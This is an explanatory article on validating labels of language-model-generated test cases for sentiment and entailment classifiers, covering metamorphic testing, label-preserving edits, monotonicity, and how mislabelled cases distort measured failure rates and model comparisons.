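# Checking the labels of test sentences written by language models: sentiment and entailment

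## What a generated test case is and how its label can be wrong

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into a fixed set of categories. To test one, a developer needs test cases, each consisting of a text and a label that gives the category a correct classifier would return. For years people collected the texts from the web or wrote them by hand, and other people labelled them. Many developers now use a language model, which can turn one labelled sentence into dozens of new ones within seconds. The new sentences also come with labels, but often no one has read them to check that the labels are right. If a label is wrong, the test can count a correct answer as a mistake.

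Two tasks show the problem well. In sentiment classification, the program decides whether a text is positive, negative or, in some versions, neutral. "I do not like the movie" is negative. In natural language inference, or entailment for short, the input is a pair of texts, a premise and a hypothesis. *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022), a study of the quality of generated language tests, reprints this premise from a standard dataset: "A man under a running shower with shampoo in his hair." The hypothesis "A man is taking a shower" is labelled entailment because the premise supports it. "A man is asleep in bed" would be a contradiction. "A man is getting ready for work" would be neutral, since the premise neither supports it nor rules it out.

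### Testing without an answer key

In software testing, a "test oracle" is any procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. Often no affordable oracle exists, and *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes this lack as a bottleneck for automated testing in general. Language is a clear example, because text to feed a classifier costs almost nothing, but people have to supply the right answers, which is slow and expensive.

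In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to test a program without knowing its correct output. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from the first point to the second must equal the shortest distance back. A tester can therefore run the program in both directions, and if the two distances differ, the program has a bug.

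The general idea is a metamorphic relation, a rule saying that if some inputs stand in a given relation, the outputs must stand in a given relation too. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the model under test. When a rule uses two inputs, x₁ is the source input and x₂ is the follow-up input made from it. A typical rule for classifiers is that if x₂ paraphrases x₁, then f(x₂) = f(x₁). The test reports a violation when the rule's condition holds but its conclusion does not.

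Cho and colleagues show such a violation from GPT-4, which labelled a premise-hypothesis pair neutral and then labelled a paraphrase of it entailment. If the paraphrase is faithful, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing the correct label. Somebody had to read the pair to find out which answer was wrong. The neutral answer was right, because nothing in the premise showed that the man was performing, and he could have been playing at home.

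When altering a text changes a classifier's answer, the error may be in its answer to the original text. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (Karanam and Bhargav, 2026) tested DistilBERT, a small, older classifier. One reported failure involves a review saying that the ambitions of the film *Pumpkin* "far exceed the abilities" of its makers. The classifier called the review positive, then negative after a typing error changed "exceed" to "exced". The review is plainly a criticism, so the classifier seems to have been wrong about the original sentence and right about the misspelt one.

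A consistent mistake, however, produces no violation. Cho and colleagues could count such cases for GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 because their test datasets already had labels. In about 23% of the entailment groups and 13% of the sentiment groups, the model satisfied the relation even though its answer to the source input differed from the dataset's label.

Differential testing gives the same text to several classifiers and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. Barr and colleagues describe two related methods for ordinary software. One checks a program against a second, independently written version, and the other accepts whatever output enough versions share. Disagreement between learned models is harder to interpret. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) recounts work in which researchers trained several models by different methods and measured how widely their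 predictions varied on each item. Wide variation helped them find items with ambiguous labels, so the fault lay with the dataset at least as much as with any model.

Neither method needs a label to detect an error. If two classifiers return "positive" and "negative" for a review that has a single correct label, one of them is wrong, but the outputs don't show which. A majority vote can identify the wrong classifier only if we assume the majority is right.

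Metamorphic testing needs only a claim about how two labels are related, not the labels themselves. In arithmetic, that claim is safe. Cho and colleagues give the example x² = (−x)². A computer can negate a number exactly, so a violation always means a bug. Paraphrasing a sentence carries no such guarantee. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) says false reports are hard to avoid in language tests, partly because a misspelling or paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning.

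### How a language model produces a case

The simplest way to generate a test case is to ask a language model for one. For their paraphrase tests, Cho and colleagues gave Hermes 2 a source text and told it to output only a paraphrase. The paraphrase, used as the follow-up input, is given the source's label. They made preliminary checks of the paraphrases but did not formally validate them, and Hermes 2 was also one of the three models under test.

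Templates are older than today's language models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language classifiers one ability at a time. The user writes a pattern with slots, such as a negation, then a positive verb, then a thing, and the tool generates every combination of the words listed for each slot. It can also use RoBERTa, a model that predicts missing words, to propose words for a slot. For the gap in "I really ___ the flight", the proposals include "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". "Regret" would turn a positive sentence negative, so CheckList lets the user sort the proposals into positive, negative and neutral lists before using them.

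In *AutoTestForge*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025) give most of that work to a language model. They prompt it for a sentence pattern, a label and a pool of words for each slot. One of their examples, labelled negative, yields "I don't think, given that I am from Brazil, that I like the flight." Its six pools hold 3, 2, 2, 8, 3 and 3 entries, enough for 864 sentences that all share one label. One of the three openings is "I can't say", and a reader who takes that to mean "I don't know" would object to the label on 288 of those sentences. The model must also grade its own templates for fluency and return only those that score at least 9.5 out of 10, but a fluent sentence can still have the wrong label.

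Other generators change a few chosen words. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests FIZLE, a 2024 method that has a language model pick out the key words of a text and then rewrite the text with those words as a guide. A related method, FLARE, adds an earlier step in which the model names the features of the text that matter.

FIZLE and FLARE both reverse the label. The result is a counterfactual, a version of the original with as few changes as possible and a different correct answer. The comparisons in *iFlip* (2026) include a plainer variant that only asks for a minimal edit that flips the label, and a system that revises its own attempts. The instruction can be very short. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) prints the prompt it used with GPT-4o, which contains an example answer that changes "I love this movie." to "I dislike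 this movie."

The word "flip" has two meanings in this literature. Researchers who want to explain a classifier look for the smallest edit that changes its output. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from an edit that changes the correct answer, which is the only kind of flip that matters for a test case. A classifier may change its output when the meaning has not changed, or keep its output when the meaning has reversed.

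### What the tester promises about the new label

Anyone who edits a labelled sentence and uses the result as a test makes one of three kinds of claim about the new sentence. The usual names for these claims come from CheckList, in which Ribeiro and colleagues defined invariance tests and directional expectation tests, both modelled on metamorphic testing.

In an invariance test, a sentence is edited in a way that should not change its label. For example, swapping one city for another in a tweet to an airline should leave the sentiment the same.

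A directional test can require the answer to change to a named label. For example, if two questions about the population of England are duplicates, and an edit replaces England with Turkey in one of them, the correct answer becomes "not duplicates". Label-flipping rewrites for sentiment and entailment work the same way. This is a demanding requirement, because the edit must make the old label wrong and one particular new label right. When Karanam and Bhargav used a rule to insert "not" into about 200 review sentences, DistilBERT's answer changed in only 28.5% of cases, and they took this as evidence that the classifier handles negation badly. They report no check of the new labels. One of the edited sentences, "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable as a consequence", hardly reads as praise, although the test required its label to change from negative to positive. DistilBERT did make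 that change, yet the sentence appears in their list of violations.

The other kind of directional test checks how a score changes. Many sentiment classifiers output a number for how positive a text is, and the tester specifies only which way that number should or should not move. CheckList appends "You are lame." to tweets aimed at an airline and reports a failure if the score becomes more positive by over 0.1. The tester does not need to know the tweet's label, so an ambiguous original matters less. The expected direction can still be wrong. CheckList also appends "You are brilliant", which is supposed to raise the score, but the phrase reads as sarcasm after a complaint about lost luggage.

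### False alarms and missed faults

Huang and colleagues illustrate a broken promise with the sentence about the movie. The source input is "I do not like the movie", labelled negative. A generator removes "not". The testing program assumes that so small an edit keeps the meaning, and it copies the label across:

- new sentence: "I do like the movie"
- intended label, the one the procedure assigns: negative
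- true label, the one competent readers would give: positive

A classifier that answers "positive" is right, but the test records an error, which is a false alarm. Leaving out the original label would not help. A tester who only requires the same answer before and after the edit would see "negative" followed by "positive" and report a violation, even though the classifier was right both times.

Entailment pairs are more prone to such accidents, because an edit to one text can change its relation to the other. In another example from Huang and colleagues, the premise says that British action wouldn't have mattered, and the hypothesis contradicts it by saying that British action would have made a big difference. The generator changed "British" to "Welsh" in the premise alone. A premise about Welsh action neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis, so "neutral" is a reasonable answer, but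 it is scored as wrong because the pair keeps its original label, "contradiction".

Suppose the sentence "I do like the movie" is wrongly labeled "negative", and a poor classifier also answers "negative". The test passes, and the classifier's fault goes unreported. In practice, a missed fault like this is harder to find than a false alarm, because developers look through reported failures and may notice an absurd label there, but they seldom reread the passes.

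With three labels, a classifier might also give an answer that is neither the intended label nor the true one, such as "entailment" for the Welsh premise. The test then reports a failure, which is not a false alarm even though the test's label is wrong, because the classifier's answer is wrong too.

False alarms caused by a faulty test case also differ from those that arise after the model has answered. *LGMT* (2026), which builds reasoning tests from logical formulas, sorts its mistaken reports into two groups. The first comes from faulty test cases, where the wording of the new text no longer matches the formula behind it. The second comes from the testing software misreading the model's output.

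### Counting a validator's errors

The remedy is to check cases before using them. *perturber* (2026) is a software service that offers 68 kinds of edit meant to preserve meaning. It includes a procedure for measuring whether each kind does so, which exposed two defects in the service's own edits. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) instead screens individual rewrites, because an edit that changes the label leads to false reports. Xing and colleagues have several models vote on each label. A validator is a procedure that accepts or rejects test cases according to whether the intended label seems to hold. A judge model is a validator that is itself a model and gives the label or a verdict on request.

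A test case is valid if its intended label is the true one. Validators can accept invalid cases or reject valid ones, and three figures describe these mistakes. In an invented example, a generator produces 1,000 cases, and people read all of them and find that 800 are valid and 200 are not. A validator then sorts the same 1,000 cases into valid and invalid.

| | Valid cases | Invalid cases | Total |
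|---|---|---|---|
| Validator accepts | 720 | 30 | 750 |
| Validator rejects | 80 | 170 | 250 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Acceptance precision is the share of accepted cases that are valid (720 of 750, or 96%). The false acceptance rate is the share of invalid cases that the validator accepts (30 of 200, or 15%). The false rejection rate is the share of valid cases that it rejects (80 of 800, or 10%).

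A tester who plans to use the accepted cases will care most about acceptance precision, but it depends on the generator as well as the validator. With the same two error rates, the validator would accept 450 valid cases and 75 invalid ones from a worse batch of 500 valid and 500 invalid cases. Precision would fall to about 86%. A validator that accepted everything would score 80% on the first batch, so a precision figure means little without the share of valid cases before filtering.

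The false report rate in *LGMT* is the share of inspected failures that turn out to be spurious, so it also depends on the model under test. A strong classifier makes few real errors, so even the 30 invalid cases left among the 750 could make up a large part of its reported failures.

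## Which edits keep a sentiment or entailment label

An edit that doesn't change a text's meaning keeps its label, because readers choose the label by what the text means. An edit that does change the meaning can also keep the label, because sentiment has only two or three labels and each covers many different meanings. For example, replacing "at home" with "at the cinema" in the review "I watched it at home and loved every minute" changes where the reviewer watched it, but the review is still positive.

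The same swap can make an entailment label wrong. The premise "A couple is watching a film at home" entails the hypothesis "A couple is at home". Changing "at home" to "at the cinema" in the premise makes the two sentences contradict each other. If the hypothesis had been "A couple is watching a film", the label would still be correct after the swap.

According to Huang and colleagues, most testing techniques assume that the new text keeps "an equivalent or similar semantic meaning" and therefore the old label. Equivalent meaning does preserve the label, but similar meaning may not, as the movie sentence that lost its "not" shows. This is a basic difficulty for filters that use similarity scores, because requiring equivalent meaning throws away good cases and accepting similar meaning lets in bad ones.

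### What a sentiment edit can promise

The safest sentiment edits change only words that carry no opinion, such as names, dates and places. These edits keep the label unless a place name is used as praise, as in "the lobby looks like Versailles".

The effect of negation on a sentiment label depends on the sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues expect a negated compliment to be negative. They allow a negated complaint, such as "The food is not poor", to be positive or neutral, and expect a negated neutral sentence, such as "This aircraft is not private", to stay neutral. Cho and colleagues, who collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 earlier papers, list a simpler rule for sentiment, that adding a negation should change the output. This rule fails for neutral sentences. It is also doubtful for complaints when the negated word is extreme, since something that is "not a catastrophe" can still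 be bad. In that case, it is only safe to assume that the negation makes the text less negative.

Even hand-written tests contain labeling errors. Ribeiro and colleagues label "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." as negative, although they label "I think you are exceptional" as positive in the same list.

Graded adjectives are easier. Changing "superb" to "good" weakens the praise, so the tester can expect that the score will not rise, and usually that the label will stay positive. The tester can't expect the score to stay the same. Cho and colleagues observe that replacing "great" with "superb" may raise a sentiment score, in which case the classifier is behaving properly. Their catalogue also includes edits that should make a sentiment stronger, such as adding an emphasising adverb or changing a full stop to an exclamation mark. These edits need a sentence that is already positive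 or negative. Under negation, they can weaken the sentiment instead, as "not very good" is a milder complaint than "not good".

Even a small graded edit can change the label near the neutral boundary. Changing "good" to "acceptable", for example, can take a review out of the positive class. The tester partly decides where this boundary lies. For models trained only on positive and negative examples, Ribeiro and colleagues count an answer as neutral when the model's probability for "positive" is between 1/3 and 2/3. Under this rule, a fall from 0.95 to 0.75 keeps the label positive, but a smaller fall from 0.75 to 0.60 makes it neutral. The probability also measures the model's confidence rather than the strength of the sentiment, so mild praise may still get a high probability. For mild sentences, it is safer to specify the expected direction of change, with some tolerance, than a label.

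Editing a sentence that contrasts two points can change its sentiment without changing the facts it states. "The plot is dull, but the acting is superb" leans towards praise. Swapping the clauses gives "The acting is superb, but the plot is dull", which leans towards complaint. The catalogue still lists swapping the phrases around a joining word as an edit that keeps the output. It also lists exchanging "but" and "although", yet "The plot is dull, although the acting is superb" gives more weight to the dull plot. A safe rewrite has to move the conjunction too, as in "Although the plot is dull, the acting is superb."

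A sentiment label also depends on who holds the opinion and when. In "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty", only the writer's opinion counts, so swapping "some people" and "I" reverses the label. Changing "I like this airline" to "I liked this airline" may suggest that the writer no longer likes it, although the catalogue lists tense changes as harmless.

A word of the opposite sentiment affects the label differently when it replaces an opinion word than when it is added alongside one. Huang and colleagues show a generator changing "Ultimately this is a frustrating patchwork" to "a sparkling patchwork". This replaces the only opinion word in the sentence, so the negative label inherited from the original is wrong. If the generator had kept "frustrating" and added a compliment, the review would have become mixed. The tester could then say with confidence that the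 sentiment score would not fall, but not whether the label would change.

For longer mixed reviews, a better edit from the catalogue is to remove every sentence whose sentiment differs from that of the whole review, which should keep the label the same. Removing the sentences that agree with the whole should change the label, though the new label may be neutral or the opposite. Both edits require a correct sentiment label for each sentence first.

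### Rules for entailment pairs

Entailment allows stricter reasoning than sentiment because its labels are defined in terms of truth. Let P be the set of possible situations in which the premise is true, and H the set in which the hypothesis is true.

- Entailment: P ⊆ H, so the hypothesis is true wherever the premise is.
- Contradiction: P ∩ H = ∅, so the two are never true together.
- Neutral: some situations in P lie inside H and some lie outside it.

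Strengthening a sentence means making it true in fewer situations, usually by adding detail, and weakening it means making it true in more. P′ and H′ are the edited versions of the premise P and the hypothesis H. The rules below assume that each sentence could be true and that both describe the same scene, with the same dog in it.

- Entailment survives a stronger premise, because P′ ⊆ P ⊆ H. "A dog is running" entails "An animal is running", and so does "A brown dog is running".
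- Entailment survives a weaker hypothesis, because P ⊆ H ⊆ H′. "A dog is running" also entails "An animal is moving".
- Contradiction survives strengthening on either side, because shrinking P or H cannot create an overlap. "The dog is asleep" contradicts "The dog is running". It also contradicts "The dog is running home", and "The dog is asleep on the sofa" contradicts both.
- Neutral survives a weaker premise, because P′ contains all of P and so still has situations inside and outside H. "A brown dog is running" is neutral towards "A dog is chasing a ball", and so is "An animal is running".

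Weakening or strengthening the hypothesis of a neutral pair is not guaranteed to keep the label. For example, the premise "A dog is running on the beach" is neutral towards the hypothesis "A wet dog is outside". Weakening the hypothesis to "A dog is outside" changes the label to entailment, and strengthening it to "A wet dog is asleep outside" changes the label to contradiction.

The remaining combinations follow from the same reasoning. "Any" means that an edit of that kind can result in any of the three labels, depending on the words.

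| Original label | Stronger premise | Weaker premise | Stronger hypothesis | Weaker hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Stays | Stays or becomes neutral | Any | Stays |
| Contradiction | Stays | Stays or becomes neutral | Stays | Any |
| Neutral | Any | Stays | Stays or becomes contradiction | Stays or becomes entailment |

*An extended model of natural logic*, by MacCartney and Manning, works directly on the words of a sentence without translating it into formal logic. It defines seven relations between expressions, including equivalence, containment in each direction and two kinds of exclusion, and groups them into the three labels. The paper's 49-entry table gives the result of chaining any two relations, and every cell in the table above agrees with it.

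Whether a generator can delete words from a hypothesis without changing its label depends on the original label. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, split hypotheses into small facts and label each one separately. In one example, the premise describes a father and daughter riding a lawn mower, and the hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand". Two of the hypothesis's facts, that the people are men and that they cut by hand, contradict the premise. Deleting "by hand" leaves a contradiction. Also changing "men" to "people" leaves "two people cut grass", which is an entailment according to Srikanth and Rudinger's labels. Every fact in an entailed hypothesis follows from the premise, so a generator can delete any of them without changing the label.

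Negating the whole hypothesis is the one simple edit with a predictable result for every label. It swaps entailment and contradiction, and neutral stays neutral because a premise that doesn't settle the hypothesis doesn't settle its negation either. The edit has to negate the full sentence, so "Some delegate finished" becomes "No delegate finished", not "Some delegate did not finish". Negating the premise is less predictable. "The man is walking a poodle" entails "The man is walking a dog", but "The man is not walking a poodle" is neutral toward it, because he may be walking another kind of dog.

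Swapping the premise and hypothesis preserves contradiction but not entailment. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used this symmetry to test BERT, a language model. When BERT labelled a pair a contradiction, it gave the swapped pair a different label about 60% of the time.

Safe relations sometimes reveal few faults. Cho and colleagues tried four that combine or chain known entailments, for example by joining two premises that each entail the hypothesis. GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 violated these in at most about 2% of tests, compared with an average of 18% over all 36 relations in the experiment. Two of the four require only that the model not answer "contradiction".

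### Why a broader word can strengthen a sentence

Using the table requires knowing whether an edit strengthens or weakens the sentence, which depends on the rest of the sentence as well as the replaced word. "Animal" is broader than "dog", so "An animal is barking" is weaker than "A dog is barking". With "no", the broader word makes the sentence stronger, because "No animal is barking" rules out more than "No dog is barking".

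Linguists call this property monotonicity. A broader word weakens the sentence in an upward position and strengthens it in a downward one. *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) lists many expressions that create downward positions, among them "not", "few", "without", "hardly", "if" and "avoid". In "Every dog is barking", "every" makes the position of "dog" downward and that of "barking" upward. Some positions are neither. "Exactly one man ran quickly" does not entail "Exactly one man ran", because a second man may have run slowly, and the reverse inference fails too.

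Two reversals of entailment direction can cancel out. *Modeling Semantic Containment and Exclusion in Natural Language Inference* (MacCartney and Manning, 2008) compares "Nobody can enter without a shirt" with "Nobody can enter without clothes". "Clothes" is broader than "a shirt", "without" reverses the direction, and "nobody" reverses it again. The second sentence is therefore weaker, as it would be with no negative words.

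An ordinary word swap can produce a wrong label. Suppose the premise is "No dog is on the beach" and the hypothesis is "No poodle is on the beach". The label is entailment, since poodles are dogs. A generator then replaces "poodle" with "animal". Without the negation, this swap would keep the label because it would weaken the hypothesis. Under "no", it strengthens the hypothesis to "No animal is on the beach". There could be a cat on the beach, so the correct label is now neutral, and a test that still expects entailment wrongly counts "neutral" as an error.

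Huang and colleagues report an edit that changed "British action" to "Welsh action" in the premise of a contradiction. A narrower word normally strengthens a premise, and a stronger premise still contradicts the hypothesis. But this premise says that the action *wouldn't* have mattered, so the narrower word weakened it, and weakening the premise can change a contradiction to neutral.

Replacing a word with a near-synonym can change an entailment label, because two words can be close in meaning and still exclude each other. In an example that Huang and colleagues present as free of defects, the premise describes a man under a running shower, and the generator changes the hypothesis from "A man is taking a shower" to "A man is taking a bath". A reader who pictures a bathtub would call the new pair a contradiction.

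Models of the time handled downward positions badly. Yanaka and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI, a large entailment dataset, and tested it on their own monotonicity problems. It answered 82.7% of the upward problems correctly but only 22.8% of the downward ones, which is far worse than guessing between the two possible answers. *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021) attributes such scores to models systematically treating every position as upward. Training data may be one cause, since Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward problems in MultiNLI's training set. An entailment model that makes this error would accept the swap from "poodle" to "animal" even in a downward position, which matters for filters that check entailment in both directions.

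### Where dataset labels depart from logic

Readers decide a pair's true label from the text and their knowledge of the world, not by reasoning about sets of situations. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed workers a photo's caption without the photo. Using only the caption and what they knew about the world, the workers wrote one new caption that was "definitely" true, one that "might be" true and one that was "definitely" false. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this kind of labelling "entailment by democracy". The method is reasonable for studying everyday language, but it provides no standard for deciding whether an inference is correct. Generated cases can follow the same convention,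 since the prompt in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeats SNLI's instructions to get labelled captions from language models.

SNLI is also labeled on the assumption that both sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which contradict each other if the boat is the same but are neutral if there may be two boats. Without the assumption, almost all contradictions would be between sweeping general claims. Bowman and colleagues admit that it also has odd results, such as a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicting "I had a sandwich for lunch today". So if a language model writes an unrelated hypothesis and labels it neutral, the label may be wrong by SNLI's convention.

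The assumption that both texts describe the same event fails when they come from different sources. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) paired claims with sentences from Wikipedia pages that were mostly about something else. They kept 1,143 pairs that an older classifier had classified as entailments or contradictions, and labelled 905 of them neutral. T5, an older model that they trained on five entailment datasets, was right only about 16% of the time when it predicted a contradiction. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, prompted with eight examples, was right about 37% of the time when it did so. A test built from such pairs needs labels that do not assume both texts describe the same event.

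People's judgments also differ from the monotonicity rules. Yanaka and colleagues created 15,339 pairs by having workers make part of a sentence more specific, then computed each label from the grammar. Three other workers judged each pair and were told to choose entailment only if the hypothesis was true in every situation the premise described. All three matched the computed label for 21.9% of pairs, and none did for about 24%. Workers could also answer "unnatural", so some mismatches reflect clumsy sentences rather than different logic. But even a well-formed inference can seem wrong. "I saw a dog" strictly entails "I saw a dog or a small cat with green eyes", but few people would draw that conclusion unless someone had already mentioned the cat.

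Readers' willingness to accept likely conclusions affects the table more. The instructions in *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) allow the label "entailment" for a hypothesis that is "definitely (or very probably)" true. If readers answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis holds in at least 95% of the situations the premise leaves open, weakening the hypothesis is still safe, because it cannot lower that share. Strengthening the premise may change the label, because it rules out some situations and may leave mostly the exceptions. For example, many readers would accept that a man with a guitar on a stage, facing a crowd, is performing. Adding that he is waiting for the sound check to finish strengthens the premise, but the conclusion no longer follows.

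The same applies to contradiction if readers use that label for very unlikely hypotheses. Strengthening the hypothesis keeps the label because it makes the hypothesis even less likely, but a stronger premise may describe just the unusual case in which the hypothesis is true. Weakening the premise of a neutral pair is also no longer certain to keep the label, because the wider set of situations can make the hypothesis likely enough to count as entailed or unlikely enough to count as contradicted. Of the edits in the table, only weakening an entailed hypothesis and strengthening a contradicted one are still certain to keep the label on this reading.

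## How wrong labels distort the count of model failures

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 sentiment cases labelled positive or negative, and 100 of them have the wrong label. A classifier that gives the true label 95% of the time makes 50 mistakes. If it is equally accurate on correctly labelled and mislabelled cases, 45 of these mistakes fall on the 900 correctly labelled cases, and the test reports them as failures. On the 100 mislabelled cases, the classifier gives the true label 95 times, and the test wrongly reports those answers as failures too. With only two labels, its other 5 answers match the wrong labels, so those mistakes go unreported. The developer has 140 reports to read, and about two-thirds of them describe correct answers.

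### False alarms as a share of reports

Let p be the share of cases that are invalid and a the model's accuracy, meaning how often it gives the true label. False alarms make up pa of all cases, and reported real failures make up (1 − p)(1 − a). The share of reports that are false alarms is therefore

pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

For 1,000 cases with p = 10%, this gives:

| Model's accuracy | Real failures reported | False alarms | False alarms as a share of reports |
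|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 95% | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 99 | 92% |

As the model improves, the number of false alarms rises only a little, but the number of real failures falls sharply. A generator accurate enough to test a weak classifier can therefore be useless for testing a strong one. False alarms outnumber real failures once the model errs less often than the generator mislabels. To keep false alarms to a tenth of reported failures for a model that is 99% accurate, the generator could mislabel only about one case in 900.

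The same formula applies to metamorphic tests that start from source inputs the model classifies correctly, as in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*. In these tests, the model's answer to the follow-up input is wrong exactly when it differs from its answer to the source input.

An error rate for generated labels means little unless we know what it is a share of. In the example, the same wrong labels are 10% of the generated cases and 68% of the reports. Of these two figures, only the second depends on the model under test. The 44% false alarm rate that Huang and colleagues give also depends on the model, if we apply their own definition of a false alarm.

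In image classification, wrong labels can be much more common among the cases models fail than in the test set as a whole. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used ImageNet, a standard set of photographs that people have relabelled twice. By one relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share rises to 28% among the images that a single older classifier gets wrong, and to 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in the main group get wrong. A tester who keeps only the cases that every model fails, hoping to collect the hardest ones, will therefore also collect wrong labels.

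Guo relates the two rates by θ = πc/f, where θ is the share of wrong labels among the items that the models fail, π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the share of wrongly labelled items that the models fail, and f is the share of all items that they fail. In the sentiment example, π is 10%, c is 95% and f is 14%, so θ is again 68%. This formula makes no assumption about where the model's mistakes fall, so it still holds when the simpler one does not.

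### Comparing two models

A model's measured accuracy is the share of its answers that match the intended labels:

(1 − p)a + p(1 − a) = p + (1 − 2p)a

A perfect model scores 1 − p, or 90% in the example. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves that no classifier can have a higher expected score, however many possible labels there are. The proof assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label, and that each true label is more likely to be recorded correctly than to be replaced by any one other label.

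If a test has two possible labels and a fraction p of its cases are labeled wrongly, the measured gap between two models' scores is the true gap times 1 − 2p. With 10% of the labels wrong, models that are 95% and 90% accurate score 86% and 82%, so a gap of five points becomes four. Only cases on which the models disagree affect the gap. In each of these cases, one model must be right, and a wrong label gives the point to the other. If both models are tested on the same cases, detecting the smaller gap with equal confidence requires about 1.6 times as many cases.

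At p = 50% the gap disappears, because both models score 50% whatever their accuracy. Above 50% the gap reverses. With 60% of the cases invalid, the better model scores 41% and the worse one 42%. A rate that high is more likely for one badly designed edit than for a whole test set, which is a reason to check each kind of edit separately.

A tester who knows p can correct the total number of failures. If F is the share of cases reported as failures, the model's true error rate is (F − p) / (1 − 2p). With F = 14% and p = 10%, the formula gives the correct 5%. The formula is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes as a way to correct failure rates reported by judge models.

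For strong models, a small error in p can change the corrected error rate substantially. If p were 8%, the same reports would imply an error rate of 7.1%, and if it were 12%, they would imply 2.6%. Having people read a random sample of 200 cases would give an estimate of p with a standard error of about two percentage points, so errors of this size in p would be common. Developers also can't use the correction to decide which of the 140 reports to investigate.

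### What a validator leaves behind

Now suppose a validator accepts valid cases at rate r and invalid ones at rate s, so that s is its false acceptance rate and 1 − r its false rejection rate. The share of invalid cases among those it accepts is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)r)

With p = 10%, r = 90% and s = 20%, the validator keeps 810 of the 900 valid cases and 20 of the 100 invalid ones, so only 2.4% of the remaining cases are invalid. For the model that is 95% accurate, false alarms fall from 68% to 32% of reports. For the model that is 99% accurate, they fall only from 92% to 71%.

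A validator that accepts a share s of invalid cases and a share r of valid ones multiplies the ratio of invalid to valid cases by s/r. In the example, that ratio falls from 1:9 to about 1:40. Accepting every valid case would lower the invalid share only from 2.4% to 2.2%, whereas halving s would lower it to 1.2%. Real filters can also reject many valid cases. The meaning check in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* accepted about 73% of the valid cases and 19% of the invalid ones.

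Rejecting valid cases does little harm only if they are no harder than the rest, since a generator can always write more. The validator in the example rejects 90 valid cases. If these are typical, they include only four or five of the model's 45 real failures. But a validator might reject sentences with double negatives or unusual wording, where the model also does badly. If the 90 cases include 25 of the 45 failures, only 20 real failures remain among the remaining 810 valid cases, and the model appears to be 97.5% accurate on valid cases instead of 95%. With 19 false alarms still in the test, nearly half of the reported failures are false.

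Acceptance precision is about 97.6% whether the rejected valid cases are easy or hard, so the tester can't use it to tell whether the validator has made the test easier. Instead, the tester can have people pick out the valid cases in a sample of the rejected ones, then run the model on them. If the model fails these cases more often than the accepted valid ones, the validator has made the test easier.

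### When the assumptions fail

With three labels, the test can catch some of the model's mistakes on invalid cases, because a wrong answer may also differ from the intended label. If it catches half of them, the share of reported failures that are false alarms drops only from 68% to 67% for the model that is 95% accurate.

Comparisons between models depend more on which wrong labels occur. If both wrong labels are equally likely and a share p of the cases is invalid, the measured gap between two models is the true gap times 1 − 1.5p, so it vanishes when two-thirds of the cases are invalid. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that noisy labels are guaranteed to preserve the ranking of every pair of classifiers on every dataset only if errors are spread evenly in this way and affect fewer than two-thirds of the labels. Edits to entailment pairs don't spread errors evenly.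 For example, under the rules for these pairs, weakening the premise can turn entailment into neutral but not into contradiction.

The model may also be less accurate on invalid cases, because an edit that the generator gets wrong may leave a sentence that is hard to read. Let b be the accuracy on invalid cases and replace pa in the formula with pb. If b is 60% and accuracy on valid cases stays at 95%, false alarms fall from 68% of reports to 57%, but missed faults rise from 5 to 40 in 1,000 cases.

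*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) gives an example of a model agreeing with doubtful labels. The same generator wrote the training and test labels for its classifier, Laya. An independent labeller disagreed with 37 of the test labels. Laya's answers differed from 39.9% of those 37 labels and from 12.2% of the rest. If all 37 had been wrong and Laya as accurate there as elsewhere, its answers would have differed from about 88% of them. Some of the disputed labels were presumably right, and Laya may also have learned some of the generator's mistakes. Disputed items accounted for only 11% of its errors.

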